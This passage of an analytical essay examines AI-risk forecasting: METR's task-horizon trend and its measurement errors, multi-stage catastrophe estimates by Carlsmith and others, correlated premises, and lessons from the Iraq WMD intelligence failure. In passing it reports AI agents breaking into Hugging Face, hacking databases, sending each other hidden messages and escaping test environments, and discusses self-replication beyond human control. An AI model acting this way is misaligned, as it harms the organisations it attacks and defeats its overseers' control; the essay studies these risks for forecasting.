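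Six months later, progress instead looked faster than expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives her January 2026 forecast for the end of the year as a median horizon of 24 hours, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would reach about 60 hours ten months later, so she had reason to revise her forecast upward even though no model had yet passed her median.

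### From longer tasks to loss of control

The other inference is about what an AI could do without supervision. Kwa and colleagues mention self-replication and adaptation outside human control among the dangers of sufficiently capable AIs. Copying itself to new computers, paying for them and staying hidden would be a long project with many steps, and a model that can't work reliably for more than an hour couldn't finish it. A longer horizon makes such a project more feasible.

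A long task horizon doesn't make it easy for an AI to escape human control. METR's tasks are self-contained, and nobody is trying to stop the agent. An AI that can ask for help or try again after a failure may do well with a 50% success rate, but an AI working secretly against people might get only one attempt. For a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success, the fitted curve gives a 99% horizon of about five minutes. This figure is only illustrative, because METR says that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very different tasks at each length.

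The measure also leaves out whether a system would be inclined to act against people. Two models could have the same horizon even if one reports an obstacle to its operator and the other hacks around it. METR's reviewers look for cheating, but they re-score those runs, so the published horizon omits the evidence from the test that bears most directly on alignment. A new high score by itself therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the hypothesis that AI systems will act against people.

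A pessimist could argue for a ratio somewhat above 1. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. An agent that keeps looking for another way after a failure may also look for a way around a security rule, as OpenAI's agents did in the break-in at Hugging Face. An optimist can reply that developers can train a model to work around bugs but not around people. Cheating rates support the optimist, since they differ greatly between models from different companies even though all those companies have trained their models to be persistent.

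### Do timelines screen off the trend?

Timelines screen off METR's task-length trend from loss of control if someone who already knew when powerful AI would arrive would learn nothing more about the danger from the trend. This is roughly true of what the trend shows about AI's ability to act alone. AI that could do most human work would have to handle long tasks, so a forecast of when it will arrive already accounts for that ability. Someone who raises their estimate of loss of control because powerful AI is coming sooner, and raises it again because new models can work on longer tasks, has probably counted the same measurement twice.

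This is less true of the speed of growth. Even if people knew that AI would first complete month-long projects in December 2027, they would still want to know how long it would take to get there from 16-hour projects. Two years would give companies and governments time to study several generations of increasingly independent agents, while ten months might give them time to study one or two.

For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI can complete month-long projects by the end of 2027. They put the chance of loss of control at 20% if that happens and 10% if it doesn't, which gives an overall risk of 14%. A new measurement then confirms the faster growth, and they judge this result twice as likely if AI will reach month-long projects by that date than if it won't. Their 40% rises to 57%, and their overall estimate of loss of control rises to 15.7%. If they also think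 that a fast approach leaves less time to prepare, and so raise the 20% to 24%, the overall estimate becomes 18%. This adds 2.3 points without double-counting, because the change in their timeline estimate alone would not have raised the 20%.

An optimist could leave the 20% unchanged. If the date is held fixed, faster growth means that today's agents are further from being dangerous, and the time before they become dangerous may also be useful for safety research.

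### Errors that successive points share

The points that new models add to METR's chart are not fully independent evidence. METR tests the models on largely the same tasks, uses the same human completion times and fits the same kind of curve, so a single mistake can move many points at once.

Time Horizon 1.1 kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, though METR revised 53 of them. The new growth rate fell within the old margin of error, but that margin estimates how much the rate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. With so much overlap, the two rates would probably have been similar even if the original tasks were a poor sample of real work.

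The measurements are weakest for long tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. According to a March 2026 METR note, about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest estimates are probably too long on average, since unusually high values in noisy data tend to be partly error. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although the analysis is consistent with anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

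The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and accommodating those failures makes the whole fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. In the same month, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less.

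Errors shared across models limit how much precision more data can add. If, for example, half of the variance in each model's measurement error comes from sources common to all models, then the 14 models METR re-measured for Time Horizon 1.1 determine the general level of the horizons about as precisely as two independent measurements would.

The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves, because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 16 hours could be anything from 7 to 37. Counting people's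 failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, the opposite direction from METR's corrections for noise.

A 2.3-fold error equals 1.2 doublings, so it shifts timelines by only about five months at the 131-day rate. Choosing the fastest trend in the table instead of the slowest changes the projected date of month-long tasks by more than a year.

An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the growth rate. METR's tasks span about 13 doublings, so overestimating the longest ones by a factor of two adds one doubling and changes the rate over the whole range by about 8%. But over a single year in which the horizon seems to have doubled three times, the same error means it doubled only twice, so the doubling time is six months instead of four. METR's author credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that misjudged long tasks could distort the apparent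 acceleration of 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a possible error in the other direction, which only METR has the data to test. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks look shorter than they are, and recent progress was faster than the chart shows.

The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so the trend since 2023 begins in this easy stretch, and some of its speed may not continue on longer tasks.

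Later models offer a partial check on that. OpenAI's o3, which METR added in April 2025, had a horizon of about two hours, and Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. That is 2.6 doublings in ten months, or one every four months, all beyond the flat region. The check is rough because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which would mean a doubling every seven months at the low end and every two months at the high end.

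### Horizons on companies' own work

The day after METR's November update, Ramez Naam (2026) challenged the chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared it with data from OpenAI and Google on how well their models do the companies' real work. Using an index of benchmark scores, he estimated METR's 80% horizon for the same models, and his estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, while he calculated from his ratios that the companies' own figures were about 12 and 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

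An addendum to the essay addresses three objections. One is that the benchmark index is a poor substitute for METR's own tests, which is plausible for the longest horizons, where METR has little data. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies whose data Naam used. He can't settle this because Anthropic has published less and redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment.

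The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because the request was confused or information was missing. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the curve described above, it does so only on tasks one twenty-fifth, rather than one fifth, as long as its 50% horizon, so its measured 80% horizon shrinks fivefold. If more than 20% are impossible, no model has an 80% horizon.

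Differences in whose working time is measured may explain another part of the gap. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own software than the people who maintained it. METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take people new to a project. If the companies' figures are based on how long tasks take staff who know their systems, we should expect a large gap.

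None of these explanations accounts for slow growth, because each would shrink the horizon by a roughly constant factor. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a 22-month delay at the 131-day rate. If real-work horizons are also doubling more slowly, the gap will keep widening, and extrapolating METR's chart will give dates that are much too early. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to establish that, but another year of the same measurements could be.

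Naam's objection weakens the argument about timelines more than the argument about loss of control. AI research requires choosing good questions and noticing when a result makes no sense, and that is the messy work on which his figures are low. Breaking into a computer system is closer to METR's kind of task, because the attacker can tell whether it worked. When the agents broke into Hugging Face in July, AI could, on Naam's reading, reliably handle only a few minutes of ordinary office work.

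### Why forecasters looked for other measures

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model depends heavily on the assumed growth of the horizon. According to the METR note, one setting, which controls how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, can put the arrival of the group's Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on what the setting should be. By comparison, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved by only a year and a half in the April update.

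In August, the group also began to extrapolate revenue and the speed-up of software engineers. The forecasters probably added these measures mainly because they needed to know what happens beyond 16-hour horizons, and METR had been warning for three months that horizons in that range were unreliable. New measures are most useful when their errors differ from those of the old ones. One company's success or a price rise can increase revenue without any gain in ability, but revenue doesn't depend on METR's tasks, human completion times or fitted curves.

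## Catastrophe estimates built from several premises

Many people estimate the probability of catastrophe by listing what would have to happen first, such as the arrival of capable AI and a failure to align it, then giving each item a probability and multiplying. This makes disagreements easier to locate. But a fact that makes one item more likely often makes others more likely too, and overlooking this can make the estimate several times too low.

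### Carlsmith's six premises

The most discussed estimate of this kind comes from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in April 2021. The paper gave the 5% figure that he later decided was too low. The estimate concerns what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking or scientific research, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over people would affect those plans. All the premises cover the period up to 2070.

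| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
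| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is valid because of the chain rule of probability. For three claims it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each additional claim multiplies the joint probability by the probability of that claim given that all the earlier claims are true. This rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds however strongly the claims depend on one another.

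Carlsmith's 65% for trillion-dollar damage therefore assumes that people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to make. Without those assumptions, he puts the chance of such damage at about 13.5%. He thinks the assumptions make the damage much more likely, but he still leaves a 35% chance of avoiding it, partly because he expects that people will have seen smaller failures first and responded to them.

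He treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, such as one that starts when somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He also warns against relying on the figure. His low-end and high-end numbers for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A rise like his, to more than 10% by May 2022, doesn't require a large change in any one premise. Raising each of the first five by a fifth, so that 40% becomes 48%, for example, takes the product from 5.1% to 12.8%.

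### One cause behind several stages

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if five stages all go badly, and the world is equally likely to be fragile or sturdy. Each stage has a 90% chance of going badly in a fragile world and a 30% chance in a sturdy one. Within either kind of world, the stages are independent.

Each stage, taken alone, has a 60% chance of going badly, and multiplying 60% by itself five times gives 7.8%. But all five stages go badly in 59% of fragile worlds and 0.2% of sturdy ones, so the true probability is 29.6%, nearly four times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer with the right conditional probabilities:

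| Stage | Credence that the world is fragile, if all earlier stages went badly | Chance that this stage goes badly too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% |

This is a fork like the one described earlier, with the kind of world as the common cause. Each stage that goes badly is evidence of a fragile world, which makes the next stage more likely to go badly. Few people would give 89% to a stage that seemed 60% likely at first. Someone who adjusts a little, giving the stages 60%, 65%, 70%, 70% and 70%, gets an overall probability of 13%, less than half the right answer.

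A shared cause can also make a multiplied estimate too high. If one kind of world has a 90% chance of bad behaviour in early systems and a 30% chance that people ignore it, and an equally likely kind has the reverse, the chance of both is 27% in either world. Multiplying the 60% averages gives 36%. Carlsmith's expectation that early failures will prompt a response is a link of this sort. So anyone who says that correlation makes an estimate too low has to say which stages are linked and in which direction.

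### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 Yudkowsky gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to the practice of breaking an event into stages, multiplying their probabilities and ending up with a small number. He described three errors behind it:

- People multiply unconditional probabilities. Even those who know better don't update far enough when they only imagine the earlier stages happening, compared with how much they would update if they saw them happen.
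- People forget that there may be other routes to the outcome, so that some of the listed stages don't have to happen.
- People avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who won't go above 80% for any stage will give at most 11% to anything that a sceptic has divided into ten stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more.

His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance of passing each, and concluded that he had a 2% chance of winning. Trump passed the first four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

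The example shows the first error well but explains only part of Silver's miss. If he had given Trump a 74% chance of getting through the last two stages and left the rest alone, his forecast would have risen from 1.6% to 4.6%. Most of the surprise was in the first four stages, which he gave Trump a 6% chance of getting through, and a single outcome can't establish that 6% was unreasonable. Yudkowsky grants that a low starting probability might not have been crazy. Bettors had also seen how Trump won those four stages, so their 74% isn't quite the estimate Silver should have made in August.

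Rob Bensinger made a related complaint about Carlsmith's estimate in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He pointed out that 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to him like a lot of confidence. None of Carlsmith's six numbers looks overconfident on its own, and the first five are all between 40% and 80%.

### In defence of multiplying

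Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used many stages to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. He called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities were already conditional, as he had stated in a footnote. He said he had left out alternative routes because he could find none nearly as likely as the main one. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

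Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprising things happening and fully absorb what they would imply. One reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example. If a frozen body survived all the early risks, which Kaufman thought had about a 3% chance, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become big and successful. In that case most of the later risks would be smaller too, including the risk that nobody ever develops the technology for revival.

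As evidence that the method works, Kaufman cited conversion funnels, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, signing up and paying. Multiplying the rates for each step does much better than guessing the overall rate. This supports the arithmetic more than it supports catastrophe estimates, because a business can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next. Its rates are therefore already conditional and include the effect of any shared cause. There are no such counts for worlds with APS systems. Evidence from forecasting is somewhat closer. A comment on Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

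The chain rule is a theorem, so the fallacy must come from the numbers people supply or from a list of stages that leaves out other routes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith discusses all three errors Yudkowsky describes and still prefers to break the estimate into stages. He argues that stating an argument in one or two premises can hide how many things have to be true, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. Someone who answers the single question "Will AI take over by 2070?" still has to suppose, perhaps without noticing, that people build the systems, deploy them and fail to contain them.

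To test whether the number of premises had affected his answer, Carlsmith restated the argument with three. He gave 65% to APS systems being possible, 35% to alignment being much harder than building attractive but dangerous systems, and 20% to a resulting catastrophe. These multiply to about 5%, as before. This is a weak check, because he says he made his numbers consistent across the versions and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

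### What other people's numbers show

In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith reports superforecasters' estimates of the same six premises, made for Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Their median probabilities in May 2023 were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. They gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did and the last three much lower ones. Multiplying the medians gives about 0.2%, but their median for all six being true was 1%.

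That fivefold gap may reflect the fallacy, but medians can also produce such a gap when everyone is consistent. Suppose three people estimate two premises at 90% and 10%, at 10% and 90%, and at 10% and 10%. The products of their estimates are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and the product of those medians is 1%.

Carlsmith updated only somewhat towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments hadn't moved him much and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. But he noted that if high numbers from them would have made him more worried, their low numbers had to make him at least slightly less worried, which is conservation of expected evidence again.

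Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, instead raised Carlsmith's estimate. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* keeps Carlsmith's first and last probabilities and changes the middle four to 90%, 75%, 90% and 80%. The product is 30%, about six times Carlsmith's, although no single premise differs by more than a factor of two. Lifland thought readers would tend to give low answers under Carlsmith's framing because they would ask how likely a particular AI system is to take over, rather than how hard it is to reach a state in which no developer anywhere deploys a system that could. Someone who thinks that state is hard to reach will assign higher probabilities to several premises at once, as Lifland did.

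Carlsmith replied that asking how the world reaches a good outcome would bring in many things his report wasn't about, such as people misusing aligned AI. He agreed that a state in which nobody deploys dangerous systems is important.

Lifland's pattern seems to be common. An analysis posted on LessWrong compared the numbers that Carlsmith's reviewers gave for the six premises and found that 13 of the 15 pairs of premises were positively correlated. If each pair were an independent coin flip, 13 or more positive correlations would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The analyst cautioned that the pairs are not independent, that a low probability of the data under a hypothesis isn't a low probability of the hypothesis, and that the calculation might not have been published if it had pointed the other way. One reviewer's answers are missing, and another gave joint answers that the analyst split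 up. The analyst said readers should put almost no trust in the figure.

Even a perfect version of that calculation would measure differences between people. Those differences could reflect a general factor of doom, or a background view that justifies all the high answers, so the calculation wouldn't show that any reviewer had failed to condition properly.

The analyst also argues that people usually make these estimates because someone else disagrees with them. Each stage that goes badly is then evidence for the other person's view, even if the estimator can't see why that view was right. Suppose a sceptic thinks each of five stages has a 30% chance of going badly, but gives a 20% chance that a pessimist who says 90% for each stage has the better model. The sceptic's average for each stage is 42%, and multiplying that five times gives 1.3%. The right method is to calculate the five-stage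 probability under each model and then average the two, which gives 12%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the pessimist is right. To be consistent, a sceptic's estimate must be at least their credence in the pessimist's model times the probability of catastrophe under that model.

Froolow, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, randomly drew one survey answer for each of Carlsmith's premises, multiplied them, and repeated this to build a distribution of estimates. The ordinary average of these estimates was about 9.6%, and the geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very high values, was 1.6%.

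Critics objected that mixing one person's answers with another's destroys any correlation between them. The two worlds in the earlier example show how large the effect could be. If one respondent says 90% for all five stages and the other says 30%, the products of their own answers average 29.6%, while products of randomly mixed answers average 7.8%. One critic proposed comparing Froolow's distribution with the products of each respondent's own answers. Those products had an average of 17.3% and a geometric mean of 2.3%, so mixing had cut the average by almost half. The comparison is rough because some respondents hadn't answered every question.

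Froolow didn't consider an error of that size decisive when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. This is reasonable, because the choice between the two kinds of average changes the result at least sixfold, while mixing changes it less than twofold. Whether mixing was an error depends on why the answers were correlated. It removes a mistake if the correlation came from respondents' mood, but it removes information if respondents had correctly seen that the stages share a cause.

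### Pessimists can make the same mistakes

An argument that many separate routes lead to catastrophe invites the opposite error. If people slightly overestimate the probability of each route, the total across enough routes will be far too high. Few people add up the probabilities. More often they call the case for doom "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough to cause it, and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

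When several routes to catastrophe share a cause, the chance that at least one occurs is lower than if they were independent. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 20% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 67%. Now suppose each route has a 38% chance in a fragile world and a 2% chance in a sturdy one, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to 50%, because the routes tend to succeed or fail together.

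Pessimists also use long chains. They may argue that two dozen things will change when AI becomes more powerful than people, and that safety measures have to survive every change at the first attempt. If the measures have a 95% chance of surviving each change, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that they survive all 24 is 29%. Raising that to 90% would require about 99.6% for each change, which sounds absurdly confident. But the same reasoning would have ruled out programs that draw pictures, since they have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right. Those abilities weren't independent, because one general method of learning produced them all. A pessimist can answer that the developers of those programs had many harmless failures to learn from. This is a better argument than the chain because it relies on the number of attempts and not on the 24 factors.

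### The 2.6% estimate and a reply

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reached a low estimate by this method while reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, set out the stages in his reply and checked them with the blogger:

| Stage | Chance, given the earlier stages |
|---|---|
| People build AI agents that could seize power | 90% |
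| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods also fail | 30% |
| People don't catch a dangerous AI, shut it down and impose a ban | 40% |
| AI is able to defeat humanity | 80% |

Bentham's Bulldog's probabilities multiply to 2.6%. He knew of the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, because each probability assumes that the earlier stages went badly. He contrasted his stages with Silver's, where a candidate who has won the early rounds will very likely win the rest. In his view, disaster still isn't guaranteed when an AI is misaligned and has given no warning. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake of forgetting how many premises an argument needs.

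Harms accepted that reasoning in stages can be good but thought Bentham's Bulldog had made all three errors anyway. He objected most strongly to a remark that taking the "outside view" of each step leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. To illustrate the problem, he imagined asking whether humanity survives superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. A modest-sounding 99% chance of survival each year gives a 63% chance of extinction over the century. Defaults that look reasonable at every step can therefore produce an optimistic or a pessimistic estimate, depending on how someone divides the question.

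Misaligned AI also isn't the only route to disaster. Harms listed deliberate misuse, a single rogue system with a weapon that nobody can defend against, and a gradual loss of human influence. The 2.6% leaves out such routes, and they matter more to the total than any correction to the stages, because Bentham's Bulldog gave about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. His estimate for catastrophe from AI of any kind is thus around 10%.

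The two alignment stages are where a shared cause is most likely. Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 70% chance of working and, if it fails, gives better methods the same 70%. An invented example shows how a shared cause could make the second figure too high. Suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment is easy, in which case ordinary training and better methods each have a 95% chance of working. Otherwise it is hard, and their chances are 32.5% and 40%. Ordinary training then works 70% of the time. If it fails, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 40% to 90%, and the chance that better methods work drops from 73% to 45.5%. Using 45.5% instead of 70% for better methods raises the overall estimate from 2.6% to 4.7%.

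Bentham's Bulldog could reply that better methods don't depend on the same facts as ordinary training. He has in mind reading a model's internal workings, testing it in staged situations, and using AI to help with the research. Some of these might succeed where rewarding good behaviour had failed. If so, he can defend his second 70%, but he has to point to differences between the methods, because saying that the number is conditional isn't enough.

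### From 2.76% to 17.42%

Liam Robins has published his numbers twice, nearly fourteen months apart, so readers can see what changed. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) used a list of eleven claims that the podcaster Liron Shapira calls the "Doom Train". Shapira argues that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of them. Robins's probabilities for the claims implied a 30.6% chance of doom. He then multiplied this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters expect humanity to be fine, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem worried.

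Within two weeks he had revised the result to 3.38%. His other numbers give that figure if he lowered his credence that AI won't try to conquer the universe from 50% to 25%, which raises the 30.6% to 37.5%. He revised his estimate again, from 3% to 8%, during a debate with Shapira (*His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*). Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gives the starting point of that second change as 3.38%.

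Between the two posts he changed his credence in three kinds of claim. The table shows what each change does to the estimate from the claims alone, before any allowance for other people's views:

| Change since 2025 | Chance of doom from the claims alone |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| "AGI isn't coming soon" falls from 15% to 5% | 42.0% |
| "Intelligence yields moral goodness" falls from 30% to 15% | 42.0% |
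| People will spot and stop a misaligned AGI, up from 20% to 30% | 34.1% |
| All three | 42.2% |

Robins revised two of these credences because of the same incidents. Models had hacked into other organisations' databases and sent each other hidden messages, though they admitted that such acts were wrong, so he lowered his credence that intelligence brings goodness. He also saw the incidents as warning shots that companies and officials had paid attention to, so he raised his credence that people could stop a misaligned AGI. The two revisions nearly cancel, adding about 0.3 points in total. Almost all of the increase in the table therefore comes from shorter timelines, for which he cites better agents and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science.

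Using the incidents twice was legitimate because one revision relies on what the models did and the other on how people reacted, which nobody could have worked out from the models' behaviour alone. Even someone already certain that intelligence doesn't bring goodness would have learned something from the reaction. Counting the attacks as a reason for worry under both claims would have been closer to double-counting.

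It is less clear that the reaction justified raising this probability from 20% to 30%, because it applies to a world in which alignment has failed and a powerful AI is trying to take over. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith had given reasons to expect little help from warning shots in such a world. Developers may correct the behaviour they saw and leave its cause in place. More capable systems will be better at predicting what people would catch, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. Some developers will continue despite the warnings, as countries did for decades after scientists agreed about climate change. If Robins had left this number at 20%, his estimate from the claims would be 46.9%.

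He may also have given the incidents too little weight. He kept his 25% for AI not trying to conquer the universe and his 20% for alignment being a tractable problem. If the incidents happened because training teaches agents to pursue success by any means, that cause is relevant to both estimates. Lowering each by five percentage points would raise his 42.2% to 45.3%.

Most of the rise to 17.42% came from a change in method. Robins concluded that his old discounts had been a mistake, dropped two of them, and replaced the one for superforecasters with a weighted average. He now gives 60% of the weight to their median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 40% to his own estimate of 42.2%. He would have got 15.5% by applying the new method to last year's claims, and 3.8% by applying the old discounts to this year's.

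He was right to drop the old method, for more reasons than he gives. He called the discounts Bayes factors (likelihood ratios), but he multiplied probabilities by them instead of odds. Applied to odds, the same discounts turn 37.5% into 5.1%. The discounts also overlapped, because superforecasters know that past predictions of doom failed and have presumably allowed for it.

His treatment of the developers is harder to defend. In 2025 he took their apparent calm as evidence of safety. By August 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for the US government to help pace progress, and companies had admitted that they couldn't stop their models from breaking out of test environments, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Robins responded by removing the discount. But if the developers' calm was evidence of safety, their alarm must be evidence of danger,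 and he should have raised the multiplier above 1. He can avoid this conclusion only by holding, as he partly does, that their calm was never strong evidence.

The weighted average now matters more than any of the claims. It treats the two views as rival models, one of which is right, so Robins's total can't fall below 40% of his own estimate. He acknowledges that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the log odds with the same weights gives 4.9%. The superforecasters were also answering a different question, about an event that kills at least 10% of humanity. His figure for doom includes 9.3 percentage points from worlds in which AI is well behaved or physically harmless and things go badly anyway, and some of those outcomes might not involve mass death.

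## Methods from intelligence analysis for correlated evidence

Robins could have spotted the overlap between his discounts by asking what the superforecasters already knew. Intelligence analysts face a harder version of this problem, because they often can't see where a secret report came from, and several reports may come from the same person. They also build new judgements on older ones and can forget how doubtful the older ones were.

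The best-documented failure of this kind concerns Iraq. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Almost all of this was wrong, and the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), also called the Silberman-Robb report, explains why.

### One source behind a hundred reports

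Until 2000, US intelligence agencies thought Iraq could have biological weapons. By October 2002 they had "high confidence" that it did, mostly because of an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who described mobile factories for making them. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not let Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports of his claims. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of mobile weapons factories, and in May 2004 the CIA declared Curveball's reports fabricated.

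In 2002, analysts believed that three other people had corroborated him, with one report each. One later took back his account. The agency had already warned that another was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts began using it again two months later.

Repetition also looked like corroboration in other ways. Analysts often could not tell whether a series of CIA reports came from one source or several. Allied intelligence services exchanged reports without identifying the sources, so two governments could seem to confirm each other when both were relying on the same person. The president's daily briefings added what the WMD Commission calls a "drumbeat of repetition".

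Analysts also misread satellite photographs. They saw more activity at Iraqi ammunition depots and concluded that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. They didn't know that the United States had more than doubled its photography of suspected weapons sites, so much of the increase may have come from taking more pictures. Counts of AI incidents can mislead in the same way. After the summer of 2026, companies searched their records for misbehaviour much harder than before, so a rise in reported incidents is evidence of worse behaviour only to the extent that it exceeds the rise in searching.

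### Judgements built on judgements

The WMD Commission uses "layering" to mean building one assessment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. The estimate that Iraq had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons came largely from gaps in Iraq's accounts and its capacity to produce such weapons. The further claim that Iraq had made much of the stockpile in the past year assumed that the activity in the photographs involved chemical weapons.

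Layering also linked judgments about separate subjects. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq had little left, but Curveball's reports about biological weapons "pushed [CW analysts] the other way". They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding one kind of weapon, it was probably hiding the other.

That inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on whether Curveball is truthful. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that he is. Iraq has a biological programme with probability 95% if he is truthful and 40% if he isn't. It has a chemical programme with probability 80% if it has a biological one and 30% otherwise. The chance of a biological programme is then 78.5%, and the chance of a chemical one is 69%. An analyst who treats the biological programme as a fact puts the chance of a chemical one at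 80%, which is 11 points too high. If Curveball turns out to be lying, the error grows to 30 points, because the chance of a chemical programme falls to 50% but the analyst has forgotten that the 80% depended on him and doesn't revise it.

A forecaster is in the same position after adopting someone else's date for human-level AI, basing a catastrophe estimate on it and forgetting where the date came from. If the date later changes, the catastrophe estimate stays the same.

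### Checking the assumptions

Agencies now teach analysts a key assumptions check, partly to catch this kind of mistake. The analyst writes down the current conclusion and every premise it needs, including those that seem too obvious to mention. For each premise, the analyst asks why it must be true, what could make it false, and whether the conclusion would still hold without it.

In the Iraqi case, analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein still had weapons and was hiding them. The WMD Commission considers this a reasonable starting point, since he had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before. Their mistake was to stop testing the assumption. They came to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment, and some dismissed contrary evidence as a cover story.

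People who worry that AI systems are faking good behaviour can make the same mistake, but dropping the worry would be wrong too. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote about the psychology of analysis, warned against rejecting the possibility of deception because nobody has found evidence of it, since good deceivers leave little. A search that finds no evidence should still lower the credence in deception slightly, and it can't raise it. The same is true of a clean chain of thought from a model that often leaves things out.

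The commission also found that some analysts had leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face these weapons, and that the estimate left this out. Anyone who publishes a catastrophe estimate should say whether it is a best guess or a cautious upper figure, because readers will otherwise average the two kinds.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

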